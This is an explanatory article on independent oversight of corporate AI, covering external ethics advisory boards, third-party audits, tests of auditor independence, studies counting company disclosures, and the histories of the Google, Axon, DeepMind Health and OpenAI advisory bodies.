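# Independent oversight of corporate AI: external ethics boards, third-party audits and their credibility

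## What is independent oversight of a company's AI, and what is it for?

Independent oversight of corporate AI is the examination of a company's AI systems, or of how the company manages them, by people the company does not control. It takes two main forms. An external ethics advisory board is a standing group of outsiders who give a company advice, usually non-binding, on the ethics of its AI. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines the systems or their management against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. Both exist because companies that build or use AI often publish internal governance claims, meaning statements that their own policies, committees or tests keep their AI safe or fair, and hardly anyone outside the company can check these claims.

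### The information gap

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants and claims on its website that "our hiring tool is tested for bias". Employers considering the tool, rejected applicants, investors and regulators may all read that claim, but unlike the company's engineers, they cannot tell who ran the test, which version was tested, or what the result was.

An outsider checking the claim would first have to define "bias". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to define precisely what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they run any tests. In one of its examples, an employer may want a hiring tool that misses no strong candidate, while another may want one that screens out the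 unqualified. A tool can do well by either standard and still pass over women or older applicants more often, so saying it was "tested" means little until someone specifies which groups were compared and on what measure.

The outsider would then need the test data and the full results, including any that are unfavourable to the company. The pass mark should also be set before the test, as Bogen (2025) recommends in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit. Someone has to confirm that employers are using the version that was tested, since retraining the model or changing the cut-off score can invalidate a good result. The outsider would also want the company's internal records of what it did when a test went badly.

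Publishing all this would close only part of the gap. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many of the relevant details should stay confidential and that it takes an expert to interpret them. They propose that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, let outside auditors see the private material and publish a conclusion. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already proposed giving auditors secured access to private information so that they could judge whether a developer's claims were accurate.

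The company that holds the information also gains by sounding careful. Brundage and colleagues write that a developer that spends heavily on safety can make much the same claims as one that spends little, so buyers have no way to reward the extra spending. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, as saying in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves."

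Internal review can fail even when everyone involved is honest. A close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, and it may not know how its product affects people it never meets. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight* that internal reviews address, at most, the concerns of regulators and customers. Their example is policing software, whose makers listen to the police before the people being policed. Job applicants are in a similar position, because the hiring tool's customer is the employer.

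People want different things from an outside check. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists validating safety claims, protecting against blind spots and increasing transparency. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that outsiders can supplement a company's expertise. According to Bogen, public-interest advocates also want evidence that regulators can use to stop or remedy harm. A confidential report that helps engineers fix the hiring tool would serve some of the purposes OpenAI lists, but it would not help a rejected applicant who wants to bring a complaint.

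### First-, second- and third-party review

Auditors classify reviews by the reviewer's relation to the company. In the convention that Raji and colleagues follow, a first-party audit is one a company conducts on its own products. A second-party audit is conducted by the other party to a contract, such as an employer that tests a hiring tool before buying it or hires a firm to do so. A third-party audit is conducted by an ostensibly independent body engaged for that purpose, typically using existing standards. The terms have similar meanings in industrial standards. *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained*, from the American National Standards Institute, counts even outside consultants as first party when they act on the organisation's behalf and for its own purposes.

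Other writers on AI use the same words differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the AI audit field, calls a contractor a second party and reserves "third party" for someone with no contract with the company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired outsider "external" and reserves "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the company has not hired. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts a different team inside the same company as a second party. A consultancy that the hiring-tool company pays to look for bias could therefore be a first, second or third party, depending on the definition used.

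Researchers have disputed whether some audits are independent. The company pymetrics, which sells candidate-screening software, hired two researchers as contractors to audit its product and marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Many members of the research community around the conference that published the study objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors.

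The broad sense of "third-party audit" is more practical, because the narrow sense leaves no good name for a hired auditor who works to a public standard. Listed companies have their accounts audited this way. But an audit can be third-party in the broad sense even if the auditor is not free to reach an unwelcome conclusion, so that freedom has to be assessed separately.

### Six kinds of outside review

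"Oversight" covers activities that produce very different things.

| Kind of review | Who does it | Against what criteria | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Outsiders whom the company invites | Usually the members' own judgement | Advice, usually non-binding |
| Audit | An outside audit body | A law, a standard or the company's own claims | A report with a conclusion |
| Evaluation | Outside testers or researchers | A set of tasks with a scoring method | A measurement of what a model can or tends to do |
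| Red-teaming | People who attack the system on purpose | A kind of harm, or a safeguard to break | Examples of failures |
| Certification | A certification body | A published standard | A certificate |
| Government testing | A public agency or institute | The agency's own tests | Findings for the developer, sometimes for the public |

These methods would answer different questions about the hiring tool. An evaluation might find that the tool scores one group lower than another on a test set, but it would not show whether the company acts on such findings. A red team might submit altered CVs until the tool did something indefensible. Bogen warns that discovering unforeseen harms through red-teaming takes a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their approach, while testing a particular safeguard takes specialists.

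People can easily read too much into a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers how an organisation runs its AI work. A company could be certified and still sell a biased tool if its procedures were in order but its measure of bias was poor.

Government testing is the most developed for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before models were released, and that developers then fixed them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also credits both with concrete improvements to the company's systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping test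 questions private matters because a model trained on them may score higher than its abilities warrant.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. How much assurance an audit can give depends on its methods and depth. OpenAI uses "third party assessments" to mean evaluations of its models, which are narrower than an audit, so a company can have many outside assessments without being audited in this sense.

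Lawmakers are still deciding which form of independent oversight they want. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, describes proposals for audits of particular uses of AI, for private "independent verification organisations" that certify models, for a government body that approves systems before release, and for assessors who work inside AI companies.

### Five tests of independence

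Independence is the reviewer's freedom from the company's money, influence and control. It comes in degrees, and five questions are enough to assess most of it.

1. Who appoints the reviewer? A company that chooses its reviewer can choose a lenient one, and can decline to invite a strict one back.
2. Who pays? A reviewer who hopes for more work from the company has a reason to go easy, even if the fee does not depend on the result.
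3. Who sets the scope? A company can steer a review towards the parts of its product that work well.
4. Who controls access? A reviewer can judge only what the company, the law or their own ingenuity lets them see.
5. Who decides on publication? If the company does, the public will tend to hear about the reviews that went well.

The questions draw on Raji and colleagues, who compared audit systems in finance, health, consumer products and other fields, and on Bogen, who grades independence by who decides which systems are covered, which questions are asked and how findings are disclosed. Four cases from their work and from *Who Audits the Auditors?* show how the answers vary. HireVue, another seller of candidate-screening software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. Journalists at ProPublica studied a tool that the company Northpointe sold for predicting whether defendants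 will reoffend, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The case of US nursing homes does not involve AI and is included for comparison.

| Test | HireVue | pymetrics | ProPublica on Northpointe | US nursing home inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoints | Company | Company | ProPublica | Regulator |
| Pays | Company | Company | ProPublica | Regulator |
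| Sets the scope | Company | Company helped to frame the questions | ProPublica | Public rules |
| Controls access | Company gave documents and interviews | Company gave its code | No privileged access | Regulator visits, reads records and interviews people |
| Decides on publication | Company; readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement | Full methods and results came out, with employees as co-authors | ProPublica | Public disclosure required |

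HireVue's audit does badly on every criterion. Raji and colleagues say that when a company picks and pays the auditor and sets the scope and access, and little happens afterwards, an audit like this one "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit". The pymetrics audit is more mixed. The company paid for it and helped shape the questions, but the researchers examined the company's code and tested it on deliberately biased data, and anyone can read and criticise their work.

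For AI, the fourth test often conflicts with the others. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who co-wrote *Who Audits the Auditors?*, explained in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that hired auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while the outsiders who do publish have the least access. The nursing home column suggests that this conflict depends on who currently holds legal powers, since an inspector with a right of entry does not have to agree to stay silent to get access.

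Legal definitions may cover only some aspects of independence. A bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) received in July begins its definition of a "third party verifier" by excluding the developer's affiliates. That condition alone would rule out a subsidiary but still allow an auditor whom the developer chose, paid and could drop the following year.

### Why an internal committee is not an outside check

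Many companies have an ethics committee of senior staff, a responsible-AI team or a committee of directors to oversee AI. Unlike outsiders, these bodies can see the code and the data and get a problem fixed before the product ships. In a case that made headlines in 2018, Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. That review was more effective at stopping a biased tool than most audits are.

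It also shows the limit of internal audits, whose results do not usually reach the public. Outsiders hear about the occasional success and cannot count the failures. On all five tests, an internal committee depends on the company, which appoints it, pays it, sets its remit, controls what it sees and decides what to release. Raji and colleagues give two examples of what can happen when findings are unwelcome. Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later proved central to its plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

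A committee of outside directors is the hardest case to classify, because its members hold no job at the company and may stand up to its managers. Shareholders have good reason to want one. But directors are part of the company's own governance and owe their duties to it, not to a rejected job applicant. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues argue that some internal audit departments have real independence from the product teams but are not enough on their own for credible assurance.

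### Ethics washing and audit washing

Ethics washing is the use of an ethics body, or of ethical language and procedures, to look accountable without being constrained. Audit washing uses an audit in the same way. Critics usually mean both terms as accusations, but the definitions depend on the effect, whatever the company's motive. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes audit washing as false assurance, in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. A sincere company with a weak auditor can produce false assurance as easily as a cynical company can.

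*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) treats the HireVue audit as a warning about ethics washing because the auditor examined a narrow use of the product, the company presented the result as showing that the product had no problems, and there was no accepted standard for judging whether the audit fell short.

A standard does not solve the problem if it requires too little. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* cites studies of how an audit can satisfy that law without fully assessing bias. A sound result can also mislead if it doesn't address what people object to. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised "100% accurate" results across demographic groups under a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, but the lawsuits against the company were about how it had collected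 images of people's faces.

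## How many companies disclose an external ethics board or an outside audit?

Very few companies disclose either one. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a study of 2,972 companies around the world, found that about 24 report having an external ethics advisory board for AI, and about five name a third-party audit among the ways they control bias. The study's publishers are UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company Thomson Reuters. They describe it as the largest study of what companies disclose about responsible AI.

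Only 0.8% of companies report an external ethics board. 9% say they have controls against bias, and 2% of those cite a third-party audit. Because the published percentages are rounded, the number of companies citing an audit could be anywhere from four to seven. By contrast, 40% of companies, or nearly 1,200, report that their board or a committee oversees AI, about fifty times as many as report an external ethics board.

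### How the researchers counted

The researchers gave each of 11 sectors a share of the sample according to how much AI in that sector could harm workers or human rights. Within each sector, they favoured the largest companies by market value and number of employees. They then adjusted the list so that roughly 60% of companies came from developed markets and most of the rest from emerging ones, and swapped in some companies that investors had nominated. They aimed for 3,000 companies but left out a few because they could find too little information about them.

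A sample like this leans towards big companies, which tend to report more. Among companies worth at least $50 billion, 16.4% reported "independent AI ethics resources", compared with 6% of the smallest. The phrase must cover much more than external boards, since even 6% is several times the overall figure for external boards. If external boards are also more common at bigger companies, they are even rarer among companies in general than in this sample.

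A large language model then read each company's public documents, such as annual and sustainability reports, web pages on governance and responsible AI, and privacy policies. It answered survey questions about the company only where a document explicitly supported the answer. Where a statement was incomplete or ambiguous, the researchers recorded "insufficient information" and kept the passage in a notes field. Under that rule, a company that wrote only that it consults outside experts on AI should not count as having an external board.

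Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample by hand. Companies could correct or add to their entries, but the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO thank only 14 for actively sharing their practices, so nearly all the data must come from what companies had already published.

The results come without an error rate, and even a small one would matter for counts this low. If the model wrongly recorded an external board at one company in 200, about 15 of the 24 would be mistakes. If it missed half of the boards that companies disclose, the correct figure would be 1.6%. Disclosure would still be rare in either case, but a difference between 0.8% and, say, 1.5% may only reflect such errors.

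### Where disclosure runs out

The more specific the measure, the fewer companies report it: 40% report board or committee oversight, 31% a team or other resource dedicated to AI governance, 3.8% an AI ethics committee and 2.7% a model registry, a formal inventory of a company's AI models. An outside auditor needs such an inventory to assess how a company manages all of its AI.

The 2.7% figure for model registries could easily be far too low, because a registry is an internal record and many companies that keep one may never think to mention it. The 0.8% figure for external ethics boards is more likely to be roughly right, because these boards exist partly to reassure outsiders, so companies have more reason to announce them.

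The audit figure is harder to interpret because the researchers counted audits only as a control against bias. An outside firm's review of a company's AI security or management procedures would not be included. Certification is also missing. About 13% of companies say they follow some AI governance framework, and a tenth of those, or roughly 40 companies, cite the international ISO/IEC standards for AI. A company can follow a standard without being certified by an outsider, so those 40 can't be added to the five.

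Even for bias, the count may miss some audits. An employer that posts an audit on its careers page to comply with New York City's hiring law might not mention it in any of the documents the model read. Still, 447 companies in the sample said publicly that they use AI-powered tools in human resources, where bias audits are best established. Even if every company citing a third-party audit were among them, they would make up less than 2% of the 447.

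The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO encourage investors to vote for shareholder resolutions that call for external assurance. They also suggest twelve survey questions for investors to put to companies, but none asks directly whether an outsider has audited the company's AI. The closest asks what processes make the company's systems accountable, auditable and traceable, which a company could answer by describing its own logs and approvals.

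The report also contains some errors. One page gives the share of companies that follow a governance framework as 28.7%, while the summary gives 13%. The lower figure must be right, because communication services, the top sector, reached only 34.4% and most sectors were below 15%. The 28.7% appears again later as the result for a separate question about human oversight, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong place. The advice to investors also puts board or committee oversight at "about half" of companies instead of 40%. Similar errors in the figures for external boards and third-party audits would be harder to catch, because each of those figures appears only once.

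### Technology companies and formal reports

The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their contribution to the UN's development goals, covered 200 of the largest technology companies in *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024). It found that 71 had published AI principles and 41 had internal governance structures such as ethics committees, up from 19 a year earlier. It gave no count of external boards or outside audits.

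The newest edition has none either. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, 77 of the 200 companies had public AI principles and 24 explained how they govern AI internally. None showed that it had carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of the AI it develops, buys or uses. The Alliance repeated that last finding in *AI governance at a crossroads* (July 2026).

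These counts use different definitions, which can change the totals more than a year of changes at the companies, so the declines should not be read as a collapse. The 2024 edition credited 16 companies with human rights impact assessments and the newest credits none with comprehensive ones, but the Alliance made its criteria stricter between the two editions. The fall from 41 companies to 24 also compares different things, since a company can have an ethics committee without explaining what it does.

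After investors approached 44 technology companies about their AI ethics, the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023) reported that external advisory committees with broad representation were rare. It did not say how many it had found, but this is the closest the Alliance has come to counting outside checks. The finding is consistent with the later figure of 0.8%, though it is weak evidence on its own.

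The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes two cases. SAP, the German software company, has an external advisory panel alongside its internal AI ethics steering committee. Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to assess the human rights effects of products it supplied to government agencies, after shareholders objected to some of its government contracts. The published assessment sets out the scope, method and detailed findings. Of the assessments the Alliance looked at, only this one came close to meeting its stricter criteria.

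Both cases show how much the count depends on how the categories are defined. Microsoft's assessment is among the fullest outside reviews that any large technology company has published, but it was neither a standing board nor a routine bias audit, so it would fit badly into either category used by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. In their own case studies, the two organisations describe SAP's training and internal committees but leave out its advisory panel. They also describe an Indigenous Advisory Council that gives guidance on AI ethics at TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company. TELUS promised not to generate images of Indigenous people with AI after hearing the council's concerns. Whether the council counts as an external ethics advisory board for AI is a judgement call, and with only about 24 companies in the category, a handful of such calls would noticeably change the result.

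A third count, *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell for the non-profit Partnership on AI, covers only the latest financial, sustainability and AI reports that 25 technology companies and 25 others had published by 31 July 2025. Of these companies, 64% stated a commitment to responsible AI, and 58% gave evidence that the board or one of its committees had discussed AI. The paper does not give a figure for external ethics boards or outside audits. The closest figure is the 28% of companies that described how they engage with stakeholders and external experts. Only 10% also described what those people had said.

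Even the 28% is a generous proxy for outside oversight. A company could be counted for describing a few meetings with academics, who would apply no criteria and publish no conclusion. Allison-Hope and colleagues also counted a topic as covered whenever the relevant language appeared, and gave companies the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO excluded borderline cases. This may partly explain why the first study found board-level attention to AI at 58% of companies and the second at 40%, although their samples also differ.

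The review of formal reports can miss relevant information, especially about AI developers. Some developers publish model cards or system cards, which describe a particular model and how it performed in tests. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that formal company reports sometimes mention these cards but do not repeat their findings, so a reader of a developer's annual report would not learn the result of an outside evaluation described only in a model card.

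### Not disclosing and not doing

All of these studies count what companies say in public. Researchers would get a figure of 0.8% if 0.8% of companies had an external board and all of them disclosed it, or if 8% had one and only a tenth of those disclosed it. The data can't distinguish between these cases, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO warn that a lack of public disclosure "does not confirm inaction".

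The study found that 72% of companies do not report any impact assessment of their AI. Katie Fowler, who directs the Foundation's work on responsible business, opens a summary of the results, *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, by stating that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments". The data cannot support this much stronger claim, because companies may conduct assessments without reporting them. Fowler later describes a similar result more carefully, writing that most companies either have no policies to protect workers from AI or do not publicise them.

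Part of the difficulty is how the results are grouped. On human oversight of AI systems, for example, the published figure of 87.6% combines companies that say they have no policy with companies that do not say either way. It would help to know how many said "no", since that answer is useful to investors. A better survey of outside checks would ask each company directly whether it has an external board and whether an outsider has audited its AI, and would count companies that answer "no" separately from those that decline to answer.

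Some companies say more in private. Investors working with the World Benchmarking Alliance contacted 76 technology companies about AI ethics from 2022 onwards, and 52 responded in some way. Seventeen of the 76 dealt with the investors but not with the researchers who compile the Alliance's public ranking, and 19 dealt only with the researchers. The Alliance doesn't report how often outside boards or audits came up in the investors' conversations, and several of the largest companies, including Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta, hardly took part.

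The counts can also overstate oversight, because a disclosed check may amount to very little. The researchers recorded whether a company reported an external board, but not whether the board had met, what it saw or whether anyone followed its advice. The World Benchmarking Alliance has the same worry about internal committees, some of which may exist "only on paper". The 0.8% figure therefore estimates the share of companies that say they have an external ethics board, and the share with a board that does any work could be higher or lower.

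The difference between undisclosed oversight and no oversight matters more to some people than to others. Applicants, customers and small investors cannot rely on an audit they have never heard of, even if it led the company to fix its product. For them, disclosure counts are the right measure because they show how often companies give the public any outside check to rely on.

| Study | Sample | Date | What the researchers counted | Result |
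|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 2,972 companies in 11 sectors | 2025 data, published 2026 | External AI ethics advisory board | 0.8% (about 24 companies) |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Same | Same | Third-party audit as a control against bias | 2% of the 9% with such controls (about 5 companies) |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Same | Same | Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
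| World Benchmarking Alliance | 44 technology companies that investors approached | September 2023 | External advisory committees with broad representation | "Rare"; no number given |
| World Benchmarking Alliance | 200 technology companies | September 2024 | Internal governance structures for AI | 41 companies; no count of outside checks |
| World Benchmarking Alliance | 200 technology companies | Newest edition, covering 2025 | Explanation of internal AI governance | 24 companies; no count of outside checks |
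| Allison-Hope and colleagues | 50 large companies, half of them in technology | Reports available on 31 July 2025 | Process for engaging stakeholders and external experts | 28%; no count of external boards or audits |

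## What can an external ethics board do, and what became of those that were tried?

An external ethics board can do whatever the company allows, which usually means seeing some unreleased products, asking questions and giving advice. The best-known boards were short-lived. Google ended its council nine days after announcing it. At Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, most of the board resigned after about four years. DeepMind's panel for its health business lasted less than three years. Two of these three boards influenced their companies before they ended, and how much each could do depended heavily on how the company had designed it.

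### Five design choices

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out five design choices: a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. They write mainly about developers of the most advanced AI and ask how each choice affects a board's ability to prevent serious harm. They rely on reasoned judgement and a few examples, since hardly anyone has studied these boards systematically.

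**Responsibilities.** A board could advise the directors on strategy, review models before release, help to assess risks, check how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider release one of the most important points at which to intervene, because the company can still hold back a dangerous model. A board that can delay a release therefore constrains the company more than one that only comments on its principles. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) recommends consulting a board even earlier, before design work begins, because changes soon become too expensive.

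Asking a board to look for hazards can also backfire, because the company's own teams may look less carefully if they believe the board is doing it. If the board has time only for a quick check, the company could miss more hazards than it would have without the board.

A board with its own legal entity can sign a contract that obliges the company to follow its decisions. The company can still refuse, and the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. The contract may also let the directors override the board. A board of employees can more easily learn what the company is doing, but managers can disband it at any time. The Google, Axon and DeepMind boards seem to have had the weaknesses of both kinds, because their members were outsiders who depended on the company for information and had no legal entity through which to bind it.

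Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it chooses its own later members, because a company that picks every new member can gradually change the board's direction. They also argue that a company should not be able to remove a member over a decision it dislikes. The time members give matters too, and none of the external boards Schuett and colleagues looked at seemed to require full-time work. Axon's held two official meetings a year. Bryson (2019) writes in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that Google's council was going to spend a whole day on one policy, and that this was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from its members, which puts the full commitment at four days at most.

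**Decision-making.** A high voting threshold makes it more likely that a board will recommend nothing. In 2022 Axon's board voted 8–4 against a trial of armed drones. Under a 67% threshold, one of those Schuett and colleagues mention, that recommendation would have failed by a third of a percentage point. It also matters who can call a meeting, because a board that meets only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency. Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board whose decisions bind the company, Meta's Oversight Board. They expect many companies to resist creating another because it would take power away from them.

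A company that funds a board directly can use the money as leverage. Meta reduces this problem by paying several years of funding into a trust in advance. Information is harder for a board to get than money, because the company can withhold it, send it late or bury it in long documents. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to compare several sources, including employees they trust.

They see less value in a board that hires its own auditors, since a company willing to be audited could hire them itself. But a board with its own budget can choose a stricter auditor than the company would. DeepMind Health's panel had its own budget and used it to hire auditors.

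### Google's council, which never met

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including a privacy economist, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year to discuss difficult questions under Google's AI principles, such as face recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary. The plan gave them no power to block a product.

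The dispute was about who sat on the council. Within about a week, the privacy economist, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew in protest at how Google had set it up. Time reported that hundreds of employees had signed a petition to remove the Heritage Foundation's president, Kay Coles James, over her positions on gay and transgender people. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

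At its first meeting, the council would have tested a face recognition policy that Google had written internally. Bryson, one of the eight members, found the Google staff involved deeply worried about the technology, and reports that the company had looked for people who would say exactly what they thought. So the council might have been useful, but nobody can tell because it gave no advice.

The episode is more useful as evidence about appointments. Google chose all eight members, and that choice was enough to end the council before it had produced any work. Google's employees had the influence that the council lacked. In 2018 they had forced the company to retreat from a military contract, and their revolt led to the AI principles that the council was supposed to help apply.

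### Axon's board, from face recognition to armed drones

Axon set up its board in 2018 to advise on AI products for the police, with no role in approving them. In 2019 it had eleven members with backgrounds in AI, law, policing, civil liberties and public policy. Axon chose the first members, and the existing board approved later ones. Axon had also invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, partly because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

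The confidentiality agreements let members talk freely about a product once it was public, but not about products in development or any that Axon abandoned. In return, members saw a good deal of information. The Axon AI Ethics Board reported in 2019 that Axon had answered every request for information. It was less satisfied with its early meetings, where company presentations left members little time for discussion.

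Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 per full meeting. It also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University School of Law, towards the cost of running the board and preparing its report. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

In that report, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products. Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. The promise required little change from Axon at the time, because the company said none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product. Still, Axon dominates the US market for body cameras, and its public commitment lasted about six years.

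In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras worn by about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada. The cameras looked for roughly 7,000 people on police watch lists. The officers did not see the matches, which others would analyse later at the station. *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, calling the trial "early-stage field research". Smith says the technology has become much more accurate.

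The board's conditions for reconsidering went beyond greater accuracy. The technology also had to work equally well across races and genders, and no jurisdiction was to adopt it without an open, democratic process. Axon acknowledges that lighting, distance and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day Axon and the police announced the trial. Friedman, by then a former chair of the board, objected that they were "just going ahead". A trial is less than the full adoption the board warned about, but on the evidence so far Axon has not met the conditions.

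The board ended in a dispute over arming drones with Tasers. Members had spent more than a year considering a plan to use such drones only where this might save a police officer from having to fire a gun. In spring 2022 they voted against even a small pilot, and specified what controls Axon would need if it went ahead anyway. On 2 June, shortly after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a far bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround those places with cameras streaming live video. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the board had never considered the drones as an answer to mass shootings.

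Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned over its plans for a Taser drone. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), dated 6 June, they accept that they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They object that Axon rushed ahead after they had pleaded with it to pull back, bypassing its commitment to consult them. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Axon said the same day it was halting the project.

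Schuett and colleagues report that nine of eleven members walked out, while the Associated Press reports that eight people did. The statement has nine signatories, and an 8–4 vote requires at least twelve members, so nine of twelve is probably correct.

Axon announced a replacement later that year, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with eleven members in the US and seven in the UK. The council comments on a limited number of products. By September 2023 Axon had bought a company that makes military drones, according to The Markup.

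### DeepMind Health's panel

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, started a health business in 2016 to work with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It appointed nine unpaid outsiders to review the business. The business's main product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses to signs of kidney injury. Streams did not use AI, although the business's research projects did.

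DeepMind Health's review panel had more freedom than the boards at Google and Axon. Its members signed no non-disclosure agreements, chose their own topics and could hire experts at the company's expense. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) lists only one condition, that it publish a report every year. In DeepMind Health's reply to that report, King (2018) calls the arrangement innovative for a technology company and says that the panel's challenges "make us better".

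Members used this freedom to commission a security audit, two reviews of how hospital staff would use Streams, a review of the company's work with patients, and a legal opinion. The legal opinion concerned a controversial agreement under which the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind patient records. It concluded that DeepMind had handled the data on the hospital's behalf and that the hospital remained legally in control of it. The UK's data protection regulator agreed in July 2017 and ruled that the hospital had broken the law by providing the records.

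The panel's first report came out the day after that ruling. In the following year DeepMind Health published its new hospital contracts, as the panel had recommended. It also fixed or planned fixes for some minor security weaknesses, improved the app's alerts and greatly expanded its work with patients. It might have done some of this anyway, because the regulator and the press were also pressing it to change. But the second report lists the panel's earlier concerns next to the company's replies, so readers can judge how well the company responded.

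In that second report, from June 2018, the panel also asked what DeepMind Health could do if Alphabet, the parent company of DeepMind and Google, told it to break a promise. The panel recommended finding a way to make the unit's public commitments hold even if its leaders changed or its owners decided otherwise.

Five months later, on 13 November, DeepMind announced that it was handing the health unit to Google. The move also ended the panel, Research Professional News reported. A company spokesperson explained that the panel was designed for a UK business and would probably not suit a global one, according to a Financial Times article republished by the trade association BIIA as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. Techzine, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the panel and DeepMind had disagreed about access to information, whether the panel's recommendations should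 be binding, and how independent DeepMind really was from Google.

A dispute over access is surprising, because outsiders had admired the panel's access. Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that it had "unfettered access". The access may have become worse, or it may never have been as good as it looked from outside. By 2018 the panel's terms had become a little tighter. Members now had to give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, and DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say on new members.

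Julian Huppert, who had chaired the panel until that summer, was not alarmed by the transfer. He expected Google to treat the data responsibly and pointed out that the hospitals still controlled it. Julia Powles, a legal researcher who had long criticised the company, replied that its promise never to connect patients' data with Google had been meaningless without a contract to back it up. The panel had also identified this weakness and published its concerns, but it could do nothing further.

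### OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI announced a council of eight researchers and other experts in October 2025. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes their role as advising the company, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. Within hours of the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults.

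OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisors unanimously advised against an adult mode for ChatGPT, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would almost certainly find a way to access the feature. OpenAI continued developing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that in early March 2026 the company postponed the launch indefinitely but said the feature was still coming. OpenAI said it wanted to work on other products first, and also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems. The council may have contributed to those concerns, but OpenAI did not cite its advice as a reason for the delay.

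The council had more obvious influence on a safeguard. OpenAI says in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it is working with the council and a network of physicians on a "trusted contact" feature for adult users. It is much easier for a company to take advice on building a safety feature than advice to give up a product, especially one that Altman had suggested would increase growth and revenue.

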